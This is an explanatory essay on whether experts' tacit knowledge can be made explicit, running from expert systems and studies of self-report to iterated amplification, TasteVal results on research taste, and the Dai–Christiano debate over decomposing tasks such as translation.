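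A better test might be to show experts a set of rules that reproduces their decisions and see whether they recognise it. Jacobsen found the induced soybean rules good enough to use, but a similar test in chess went differently. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan used a learning program to build a decision tree for endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. It predicted whether the side with the knight was about to lose. Michie says the tree was fast and accurate but made no sense to a chess master. The masters clearly did not have that tree in their heads, but they might have had other rules, because many different sets can fit the same positions.

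The Dreyfuses also made a prediction that is easier to check: no expert system would ever be as good as the experts. This was too strong, since MYCIN performed as well as specialists in its evaluations and the induced soybean rules agreed with pathologists in nearly every case. But the brothers were right to expect many special cases. In the tumour study, rules with 42 alternative sets of conditions reached 41% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the most typical set for each location, leaving 20, accuracy fell to 29%.

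### Reasons that depend on the question

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen encountered the problem while maintaining Garvan ES-1, their expert system that added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners interpret blood tests. The laboratory equipment behind Garvan ES-1 stayed the same, unlike the computers that XCON configured. Yet Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, says that after years of maintenance there was always one more major error to fix or important fact to add.

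Compton and Jansen (1990) argue in *Diabetes expert systems* that the problem lay in how experts explain their decisions. When asked for a reason, experts justify the decision and never report how they reached it. The justification depends on the context, where it is accurate and adequate, but it stops working when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

A pathologist might say that a plant has powdery mildew because the mildew is on the upper surface of the leaves. This is an excellent answer to a colleague who suspects downy mildew, but the pathologist would probably mention a different symptom if the colleague suspected some other disease. The pathologist chooses a symptom that distinguishes powdery mildew from the suspected disease, but the answer doesn't mention that disease. The jelly-bean rules failed in the same way. Some failures that seem to come from experts being inarticulate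 are therefore cases of the interaction problem, and a more articulate expert would not prevent them.

Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps the context. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives an example. Suppose the system has a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and it stored the frog that prompted the rule. If the system then calls a toad a frog, the expert corrects the answer and picks a feature that the stored frog lacked, such as short back legs. The correction becomes an exception to the frog rule, so it applies only to animals that croak. The expert never edits an old rule and never has to describe toads in general.

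Richards credits this method with commercial success that many expert systems of the time never had, and says specialists could add rules themselves with little help from a knowledge engineer. But she is a researcher in the field, and commercial success is not a controlled comparison. Still, the method makes sense if experts are better at comparing two cases than at giving general instructions. Someone building a tree of subtasks could likewise show a specialist a wrong answer from the tree and ask what made that case different.

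Not all of Garvan ES-1's maintenance came from the way experts talk. Menzies also describes a study by Jason Catlett, who trained a learning program on either half or all of the available examples for eleven problems. Using all the examples instead of half lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point on average, but the decision trees grew by 53%. The program kept finding exceptions even though no expert had to justify anything. This suggests that some subjects have a long tail of unusual cases, which any explicit set of rules will take a long time to cover.

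Experts' accounts also change over time. In a study by Mildred Shaw that Menzies reports, geologists built models of their subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One geologist understood only about three-fifths of her own model. She understood 31.2% of a colleague's model and agreed with 8.3% of it. A knowledge engineer who interviews several specialists therefore can't assume they are all describing the same body of knowledge.

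### What people can report about their own judgement

Psychologists have tested self-knowledge more directly. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. All four pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why anyone would make them, rather than by observing their own thinking.

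The shoppers who compared identical stockings were not experts, and there was no difference in quality for them to report. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) also argued, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, that people who think aloud during a task can often say accurately what they are attending to, but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they acted as they did. If so, a knowledge engineer learns more by watching a specialist work through a case than by asking for a rule. Feigenbaum recommended something close to this.

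A problem found in research on professional judgement matches the soybean results more closely. In a 1971 review of that research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the importance judges said they gave each piece of information with the weights that best predicted their decisions. Judges tended to overstate their use of minor clues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. An expert with this bias could name all the right symptoms and still explain badly how to combine them.

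Experts also leave out whole steps. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a method that takes an expert through a task and asks about the decisions behind each step. The surgeons described an average of 44% of the listed steps without prompting and 66% with it. Feigenbaum was therefore right that good questions bring out much more, but the surgeons still missed about a third of the steps on average. They may have missed more, because the list included only steps that at least one surgeon had put into words. Interviewing several experts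 should help when they forget different steps, but not when none of them can express the knowledge.

### Formulas that beat the judges

Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) suggests that some expert judgement is surprisingly simple, though the evidence so far might make it seem too subtle to break into pieces. Goldberg took the decisions of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that multiplied every test score by a fixed weight and added up the results, choosing the weights that best reproduced that clinician's decisions.

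Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The average correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula can do better than the clinician it imitates because it uses the same weights every time, whereas a tired or distracted clinician doesn't. The improvement was small and both correlations were low, but nothing suggests that the clinicians had a valuable intuition that the formulas missed.

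Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports a similar result in graduate admissions. An admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the students. A formula fitted to the committee's decisions reached 0.25. When Dawes put the measures on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48. Equal weights also beat the fitted formulas on Goldberg's patients, with a correlation of 0.34.

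The success of equal weights suggests that the experts' useful contribution in these tasks was knowing which facts mattered and whether each was a good or a bad sign, which they could easily state. They could not state how they weighed the facts, but a formula did better without their weighting.

Michie saw much the same division of labour when building expert systems from examples. He says that a specialist who can't articulate whole rules can easily name the relevant measurements, though some of them turn out to be redundant. But somebody has to name them. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield gave a commercial learning program ten pairs of numbers, each labelled by whether the two numbers were equal. The program divided the possible values into blocks labelled "yes" and "no", and never found the rule "X equals Y". Bratko and Michie replied that the program would find the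 rule at once if given "X equals Y" as a feature, and that handwritten rules need the right features too. Both points are fair, and together they show how much the result can depend on the choice of features.

This moderately supports the escape argument, which depends on people being able to state the top of a tree of subtasks, because naming the facts that matter is a lot like naming the first few sub-questions. But naming those facts is easier when the same kind of case comes up hundreds of times, as it did for the clinicians and the pathologists, than in a new research problem, which has no ready list of relevant measurements.

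Equal weights will not always work either. The pathologists' soybean rules averaged the significant symptoms equally and still ranked the wrong disease first in about a quarter of cases. Equal weights probably suit applicant selection better because a high test score is a good sign for any applicant, whereas leaf spots may be evidence for several diseases and against others. Learning from diagnosed cases helped a great deal with the soybean diseases.

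In all of these experiments, somebody had described the patient or plant as a list of facts before the rules or formulas were applied. The Illinois group deliberately chose features that a grower could record without a microscope or training in plant pathology. The grower looked at the leaf and decided whether its spots had yellow halos, and PLANT/ds used the grower's answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of skill in Polanyi's example of recognising a face, where the expert already has difficulty saying what the features are.

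## What changes when a learned model answers the subtasks?

In a tree of subtasks, a learned model can also make the observations that PLANT/ds left to the grower, so it matters where the model's skill comes from. In the early experiments on amplification, all of that skill came from the decomposition, whereas current language models have most of theirs before anyone decomposes a task.

### The 2018 training loop

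Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the cycle of amplification and distillation into a working program. It has an overseer, a model that learns to answer questions, and a second model that learns to imitate the overseer. Four processes run at once:

1. The overseer takes a question, puts a sub-question to the model and reads the reply. After a fixed number of sub-questions, the overseer gives a final answer. The program records every step.
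2. The imitator trains on these records, learning which sub-questions the overseer asks and how the overseer combines the replies.
3. The imitator takes the overseer's place and works through many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers. The pairs leave out the steps in between, so the model learns to answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so its help is worthless. But the overseer can answer the easiest questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help on easy questions, the overseer can answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to copy those answers too.

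The overseer supplies the sub-questions and the way to combine the replies. The overseer also supplies the standard for a good answer, because the loop has no outside score. In the paper's example, an overseer comparing two designs for a transit system asks separately about usefulness, cost and risk. Weighing these against each other requires value judgements, which the model has to learn from the overseer's answers.

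The experiments used much simpler problems. In one, the program receives a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. If σ(x) is where item x goes in one shuffle, and σ^k(x) is where it goes in k shuffles, the decomposition is:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To follow an item through 13 shuffles, the overseer asks the model where it goes in six, asks where the result goes in six more, and looks up the last shuffle. Following an item through two or three shuffles takes only lookups. Once the model has learned to answer those questions, the overseer can use its answers to follow an item through four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63.

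The other four tasks were similar; one was finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned all five. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. The program consulted the overseer only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

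However, the overseer in all five tasks was a hand-coded algorithm rather than a person, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The lookups always returned the right fact, so the code and the lookups contained everything needed to work out every answer, as PUFF's rules did for its diagnoses. Training produced a faster version of a method somebody had already written down. This was a success for distillation, but it doesn't support the escape argument, because none of the tasks had an unstated part.

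### Knowledge from pretraining

The 2018 models used vocabularies of 10 to 30 symbols and contained no information about the world. A current language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. If an overseer asks what a tram line might cost, the model can give a sensible estimate based on pretraining text about similar projects, even if nobody has divided the question into land, labour and track.

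The overseer can therefore stop decomposing much earlier, but the replies now include judgements that the overseer never supplied. The 2018 model could learn what makes a good transit system only from the overseer. A pretrained model has already absorbed many opinions about transit, which can enter the tree through any subtask. Whether an overseer can check such replies is a separate problem.

The escape argument also holds only if pretraining covered what experts leave out of their explanations. Two studies from October 2026 are relevant to this condition.

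### What a model found in tutors' replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used conversations between maths tutors and children in grades one to five. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake, followed by replies from a novice tutor and an expert. The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. GPT-4o produced eight steps, beginning with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the child's effort.

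They compared these steps with guidance from earlier researchers, who had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, the method used in the surgery study. The interviews produced three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. The strategy and the intention each have ten options plus "other".

People with no experience of tutoring maths then each replied to five mistakes, after reading one of four sets of guidance or none. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the average score of the expert's reply minus that of the novice's reply to the same mistake.

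| Guidance | Novices | Gap behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Model's steps, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps from the interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, any number | 91 | −0.09 |

With the model's unrestricted steps, the gap between novices' and experts' scores was 0.517 points smaller than with the interviewed experts' guidance and 0.932 points smaller than with no guidance. The remaining gap was too close to zero to distinguish the two groups' scores.

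Most of the advantage over the interviewed experts was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of the replies in the best group opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". The interviewed tutors' menus list encouragement as one of ten options, while the model made it the second step and the last step. Like the soybean pathologists, the tutors included the right element but did not convey how much it mattered.

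Encouragement is hardly specialist knowledge, either. In a companion test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its overall scores were no different whether it used the steps inferred from experts or tips from a Georgia college's web page about correcting students in any subject. The inferred steps scored about 0.4 points better on usefulness and 0.3 worse on caring. The expert conversations therefore did contain something about teaching maths that the general tips lacked, but this is not what helped the novices most.

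The form of the guidance mattered too. When GPT-4o worked from the same conversations but had to write exactly three steps, its guidance was no better than the interviewed experts'. Some of the experts' disadvantage may therefore come from the three-step format, which is more a list of options for classifying decisions than a set of instructions. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the nine steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the three-step guidance.

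This brief experiment covered one subject and measured the quality of replies, not what any child learned. GPT-4o also wrote the guidance and did most of the scoring. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Rescoring with xAI's Grok gave similar results. Two Claude models from 2025 also succeeded when the companion test was repeated, but the older Claude 3 Haiku failed, and the interviewed experts' guidance was better than anything Haiku inferred. Some models can recover more from experts' behaviour than others, and all the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

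### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next is closer to what people usually mean by tacit expertise than the modest skill of saying "good try" to a child. Researchers often call this taste, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it on eight tasks from AI research.

The real tasks are secret, but an example shows their format. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts well-written text in all nine. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. Somebody has to decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages, how strictly to filter the Chinese ones and which idea to test first.

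The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end processor. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent. At least two worked on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best score has doubled about every three months.

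This is better evidence for the escape argument than the tutoring study. Nobody gave Opus 5.5 rules for choosing experiments, and no solutions to the tasks existed online. The experts competed by doing the work, so the result doesn't depend on how well they explain it, and the scores were based on a measured outcome. TasteVal is itself a small decomposed system, and dividing the work didn't measurably lower the score. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

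Some of the skill does look like intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. But Opus 5.0 also chose experiments better when it reasoned more in writing. At its highest reasoning setting, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and the conditions for stopping early. A knowledge engineer could have quickly learned both habits by interviewing a good scientist.

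### Do the models have tacit knowledge?

A system can behave as if it follows a rule without containing anything that corresponds to the rule. The behavior of a network that tells cats from dogs may fit a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils equally well. An expert system is at the other extreme because it stores its rules. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models fall in between and have tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990.

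Davies's main condition is that a model must use one internal mechanism for all the answers that depend on the same fact. If it answers "Paris" to ten differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, it should use the same component each time. The inputs and outputs must also mean something, and inputs with similar meanings must share a feature that activates the same component. Davies thought neural networks fail this last condition because a word like "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding replies that language models represent similar meanings by similar patterns, and that this is enough to meet the condition.

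Budding's evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early language model, GPT-J. They found where the model seemed to store a fact and edited it to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then usually answered "Rome" to reworded questions too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one answer. Budding notes that the edits were imperfect and that other researchers found edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. She also notes that some philosophers wouldn't call any of this knowledge.

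But GPT-J can readily output the Eiffel Tower's location. Davies's term describes how a system stores knowledge, whereas the pathologists had difficulty putting theirs into words. Budding's argument is a good reply to the view that language models only repeat memorised sentences, but it doesn't settle whether they have the kind of knowledge that knowledge engineers failed to collect.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that no set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does. If one could, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the paper concludes that whatever the models can do beyond expert systems must be what rules cannot capture.

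People have tested only the expert systems they managed to build, most of them from a few hundred or a few thousand rules. The soybean experiment showed that one set of rules can be far better than another on the same task, so the weakness of the rules people wrote is poor evidence about how well other rules could work.

Cheng's other argument is that no number of if-then rules could capture some skills, even in principle. The example is a cook in an old Chinese story who carves oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, how deep the blade is and how hard he is pressing. Cheng thinks rules cannot capture this skill because these quantities are continuous and all affect one another. That conclusion is too strong. A language model runs on a digital computer as a finite list of exact instructions, so somebody could print out whatever skill it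 has. But it may well be impossible to write a version short enough for a person to understand. Expert systems needed such a version because people had to write and maintain the rules, so this weaker conclusion is enough for the escape argument.

### Skills that leave few written traces

Pretraining can supply only knowledge that the training text reflects. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces this objection to the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued in 1990 that expert systems cannot hold knowledge embedded in social practice, and in 2018 that deep learning does not acquire it either. Collins and Thorne (2026) extend the argument to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*.

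One example is a type of gas laser that many laboratories once struggled to build. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to an electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so people put it on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which was essential. They could build a working laser this way without knowing why it worked, and the reason became widely understood only later. A model trained on the papers of the time would presumably have made the same mistake of putting the capacitor on the bench.

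Collins and Thorne also describe how gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a competently written paper by a physics professor. The physicists had never heard of the journal, its authors kept citing one another, and the argument resembled old attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne think people learn to make such judgements through years of conversation in small groups of experts, which language models can't join. But a model with a search tool could look up several of these clues. Deciding how much mutual citation is too much would still take judgement.

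They concede that models may soon learn from speech, though they think this would require something as structured as an apprenticeship. They also claim, more boldly, that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down. The TasteVal results are hard to reconcile with this claim, because the tasks were new and the best score still rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. But AI research is unusually well documented, which makes it a favourable subject for a language model. King, who helped build some of the first robot scientists and is optimistic about automating research, still lists "tacit experimental understanding" among the things people do better.

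The laser example also suggests that the lack of text matters less when a subagent can test its attempts. Anyone who builds the laser can see whether it works, so a subagent with access to a laboratory could try different arrangements until it found that the lead had to be short. Missing text is a more serious problem when each attempt is slow or nobody can tell whether it succeeded.

### Skills without feedback

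Every TasteVal task has a quick and accurate score, which real research rarely has. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn ran another version in which the model got no practice scores and did not know how they would calculate the final one. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Removing the feedback apparently cut each model's score by about half, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts never attempted this version, and their scores might have fallen just as much.

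In almost every run, the models made their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Replacing missing feedback therefore seems to be a separate skill, one the newer model was better at.

Models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Oddly, this part of the expertise is easy to state, and an overseer could correct the weakness with one sentence in the instructions.

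TasteVal does not cover choosing which problems are worth working on, where feedback may take years. It also provides little evidence about originality. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks with no outside score, so all the feedback has to come from how the overseer combines the model's replies to the subtasks. If the overseer can't tell a good reply from a merely plausible one, training will not correct the errors the model learned in pretraining.

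### Errors shared by every copy

In Ought's thought experiment, the assistants are copies of you. The subagents in a real system are often copies of one model, so their errors are not independent. If three independent workers each get a question wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong on only one question in 1,000, but three copies of a model with the same error rate can all be wrong more often than that.

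*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tests this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by having three copies of a model assess the same teammate. It reports that all three were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Some of this is unavoidable, because certain situations are hard for any model. After adjusting for difficulty and each model's accuracy, there was no excess for two small models, Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as expected. The excess grew with accuracy, and the copies' shared transcript explained only part of it. Because the excess is a ratio, a more accurate model could still have fewer joint failures overall, but asking another copy is less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

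Using different models helps less than you might hope, because they sometimes all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all missed the same 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and the same 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each. Such shared failures were far more common than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest, and the gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company. The counts are small, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

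*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research on different questions.

Copies of a model may offer some of the consistency that helped Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians, and averaging several replies removes some of the remaining random error. Averaging doesn't correct a misconception that all the copies share. By returning their sources, subagents could reveal that the Chernobyl reports all relied on a single interview, but they can't reveal a common source this way when it is the model's own training.

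A faulty MYCIN rule harmed only the consultations that used it, whereas a language model's misconception can affect any subtask it bears on, including choosing the sub-questions and reviewing the answers. But a single correction to the model may fix all those subtasks. The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion, such as an experiment. In TasteVal, the researcher and the coding agent were often both Claude models, but a shared mistaken belief about which data to use would still have led to a poor experimental score.

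## Can amplification reach a skill that nobody can spell out?

Claude Opus 5.5 could choose good experiments before anyone gave it a subtask. Nobody had such a model when Christiano was developing amplification, so it would have had to build most skills, including those nobody can write down, from a tree of small questions. Translation was an obvious test, because neural networks trained on pairs of matching sentences already translated well, and nobody could state the rules they had learned.

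### A sentence in small pieces

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the problem with Christiano in a series of online comments. He imagined an overseer who is an expert translator, better than any machine, and a tree of workers who each see only a few words at a time as a safety measure. Dai could think of only one way for the tree to match the best translation software. Each worker would act as a "human neuron", doing part of the software's neural network arithmetic by hand without using their knowledge of either language.

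Christiano thought the tree could develop its own method of translation. One part would work out what the text means, and another would express that meaning in the second language. A worker might ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, or where similar constructions appear in a database.

Dai asked for a worked example and supplied a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure was roughly this:

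1. Divide the sentence into two parts, in every possible way.
2. For each division, ask what the first part could mean and how plausible each meaning is. Ask the same about the second part.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what the two parts could mean together, and how plausible that is.

The workers treat each part the same way, down to single words. If they divide the sentence after "class", they might read the first part as a noun phrase that refers to certain children and the second as a verb phrase that attributes restlessness to whatever noun it follows. Together, these readings mean that those children were restless. To judge how plausible this is, the workers ask what would follow if it were true, how else the writer could have said it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

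Each worker returns a list of possible meanings and how plausible each one is, instead of a single verdict. As with the answers that worked for the jelly beans, a later worker can combine the lists using context that the earlier workers never saw. But it works only if the right meaning is on the list. The procedure easily finds the reading in which some of the undisciplined children were restless. Christiano took Dai's other reading to be that the undisciplined children tended to be restless in general. He thought the tree would have to go much deeper to find that one, perhaps by searching a very large database for the idiom or by testing meanings close to the obvious one.

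He also called the full tree exponentially slow. The sentence has 20 words, so if nobody reuses an answer, workers have to interpret a phrase 3^19 times, or about 1.2 billion. Storing the answers greatly reduces the work, because the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. Those runs can be divided in two in a total of 1,330 ways, and if each part has five possible meanings, workers still have about 33,000 combinations to judge. Distillation was supposed to remove most of this work.

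### Harder to learn than translation

Dai replied that the lower questions might be harder for a model to learn than translation. Software could already learn to translate from examples, but as far as he knew, no software could learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate. A tree that depends on explicit linguistics would then fall behind a network that translates without it, even if the tree would eventually give the right answer.

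His second example, from chemistry, was predicting some property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would ask for a simulation, which is probably much harder to learn than predicting that one property directly. An overseer who doesn't would first have to ask the tree to discover quantum mechanics.

Christiano agreed that the subtasks must not be much harder to learn than the task, and said that amplification would be almost trivial without that restriction. But he denied that the tree had to use linguistics or quantum mechanics. If an ordinary learning system can find a pattern that predicts well and has no visible explanation, amplification should find and use that pattern too. He compared the worst case to a sealed box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates. You can observe its inputs and outputs, but at some point you have to guess and check, however clever you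 are.

Dai then asked why the overseer shouldn't simply train a separate model on the measured properties of molecules and let the tree use it. Christiano said things could end up like that, though he expected a more natural way to do it. He added that people would still need grounds for trusting a pattern that nobody could explain.

Much of the original idea was lost in this exchange. If the tree calls a model trained on examples, it can use a skill that nobody has spelled out, but that skill comes from the examples rather than the decomposition.

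Dai cared about translation partly as an analogy for corrigibility, AI researchers' term for helping a user and keeping the user in control. Amplification needs to preserve the overseer's sense of what corrigibility means, which may be unstated, like people's knowledge of a language. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that a system that learned corrigibility in small chunks would take words too literally and lack common sense about what people want. Christiano proposed the same remedy he had for translation, which was to have the system learn to use outside information, including human expertise.

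A skill may also depend on concepts the overseer has never heard of. Dai's example was implicature, linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without saying it. An overseer who lacks the concept can't put it in a question, so the tree would have to invent it. Dai noticed that this makes the claim for amplification hard to test. A defender can answer, for any task a critic names, that a big enough tree would do the necessary science first.

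### Finding the wrong answer in a tree

Dai's other objection was about learning from mistakes. Suppose the tree has to choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence, A and B, and scores each by multiplying two workers' estimates. A gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the tree chooses A. A customer then reports that B was right. Lowering 0.5 to 0.46 would have fixed the translation, as would lowering 0.6 to 0.55, raising 0.7 to 0.76 or raising 0.4 to 0.43. The worker who was wrong can't be identified from the report, and a real tree might contain thousands of estimates.

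Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The standard solution for neural networks is backpropagation, which calculates how much each number inside the network contributed to the error and changes them all slightly. Some of the changes after any one sentence are unhelpful, but over millions of sentences the helpful ones add up. Dai asked what the equivalent was for a tree of questions.

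William Saunders, a researcher who later joined Ought, proposed tracing the error down from the top question, the only one whose right answer is now known. The method is to work out how each reply used to answer that question would have to change to make the result more correct, then do the same for the questions below. One pass visits every question once, so it takes about as much computation as the original run.

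In his example, an overseer who doesn't know that a vase can break checks the tree's shared notes, finds nothing about it and breaks the vase. Tracing the error shows that a note that vases are breakable would have led to a better decision, so the process adds one. The next time, the overseer runs the same search, finds the note and takes more care.

Dai pointed out that the fault may lie in how a worker combined the replies rather than in any reply, and that several different changes might each fix the result. Saunders suggested adjusting every part that might be at fault and correcting any harm on the next pass, as in neural network training. But he conceded that this could be harder with separate pieces than with continuous numbers, because trying out combinations of changes takes exponential time. There is no obvious way to change the sentence "vases are breakable" by 1%, as one can with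 a number in a network.

Saunders had also suggested running several versions of a question in parallel. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if everyone misunderstood the same word, or if the whole field of linguistics was wrong about something.

Christiano expected to save each mistake in a collection of past experience instead of using tracing. The tree would consult this collection when making later decisions. Saunders thought this left the same difficulty, since someone still has to work out which decisions a past mistake should change, and checking every mistake at every question would be far too slow.

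### What pretraining changed

The first objection no longer applies to translation itself. A current language model can translate Dai's whole sentence directly, so an overseer has no reason to divide it into phrases, and Christiano's procedure would only slow the model down.

The expert-systems precedent still applies to any skill the model lacks. For example, many laboratories struggled to build the gas laser, and a model trained on the papers of the time would lack the skill to build it. An overseer could get the capacitor into the right place by deriving the need for a short lead from the theory of electronics, or by having subagents try different arrangements, which is Christiano's guess and check. Somebody could also collect examples and train a model on them. Only the first method requires making the skill explicit, which is the requirement that held expert systems back.

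Pretraining has changed the credit assignment problem too. In 2018 Dai observed that a programmer fixing translation software can use an ordinary speaker's intuition about the language to tell whether an intermediate result makes sense. He thought a tree of workers who each saw a few words had nothing similar. A pretrained model does have something similar, so it can read the record of a failed run and point to the step that looks wrong. This makes a process like Saunders's much more practical.

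The model can only recognise bad steps in subjects it understands. If it lacks the skill that a subtask needs, it may approve the faulty step when it checks the record. Ripple-down rules also depended on the reviewer's understanding, since an expert had to look at each wrong conclusion and supply the exception.

### Ramanujan and the limits of intuition

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a favourite example of a thinker whose work doesn't seem to divide into pieces. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah told the story on a podcast, Ramanujan would hear a very difficult problem and answer it immediately. When people asked how, he said he had asked himself what sort of answer the problem should have, realised that it was a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside further fractions), and asked himself which one. In this account, he split the problem into two sub-questions, but no ordinary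 mathematician could answer the second.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, doesn't think intuition of this kind is a special way of thinking. You can't observe how your brain works out where a ball will land, or how "forty" comes to mind when you read "5 × 8". Harth argues that people use the word "intuition" only when they can't explain a result afterwards. You can prove that 5 × 8 is 40 by adding, so nobody calls it intuition, even though the answer came in the same hidden way.

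Harth considers this close to bad news for factored cognition, though it may sound like good news. If the steps of all thinking are hidden, every decomposition tree ends in steps that nobody can divide, which he calls primitives. A computer scientist may know at once that 2^10 is 1,024, while somebody else has to keep doubling. A chess master has primitives for judging positions. Ramanujan had a primitive that most people could not reproduce with a month's work.

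A tree therefore has to use the primitives its workers already have or help them acquire new ones. People usually acquire them through talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours, though he doubts it is literally true. At 15 minutes per workspace, that is 40,000 workspaces, and each worker would learn from the others only what they had managed to write down. Harth says you could start with an expert, but the tree could not add much to the primitives the expert already has.

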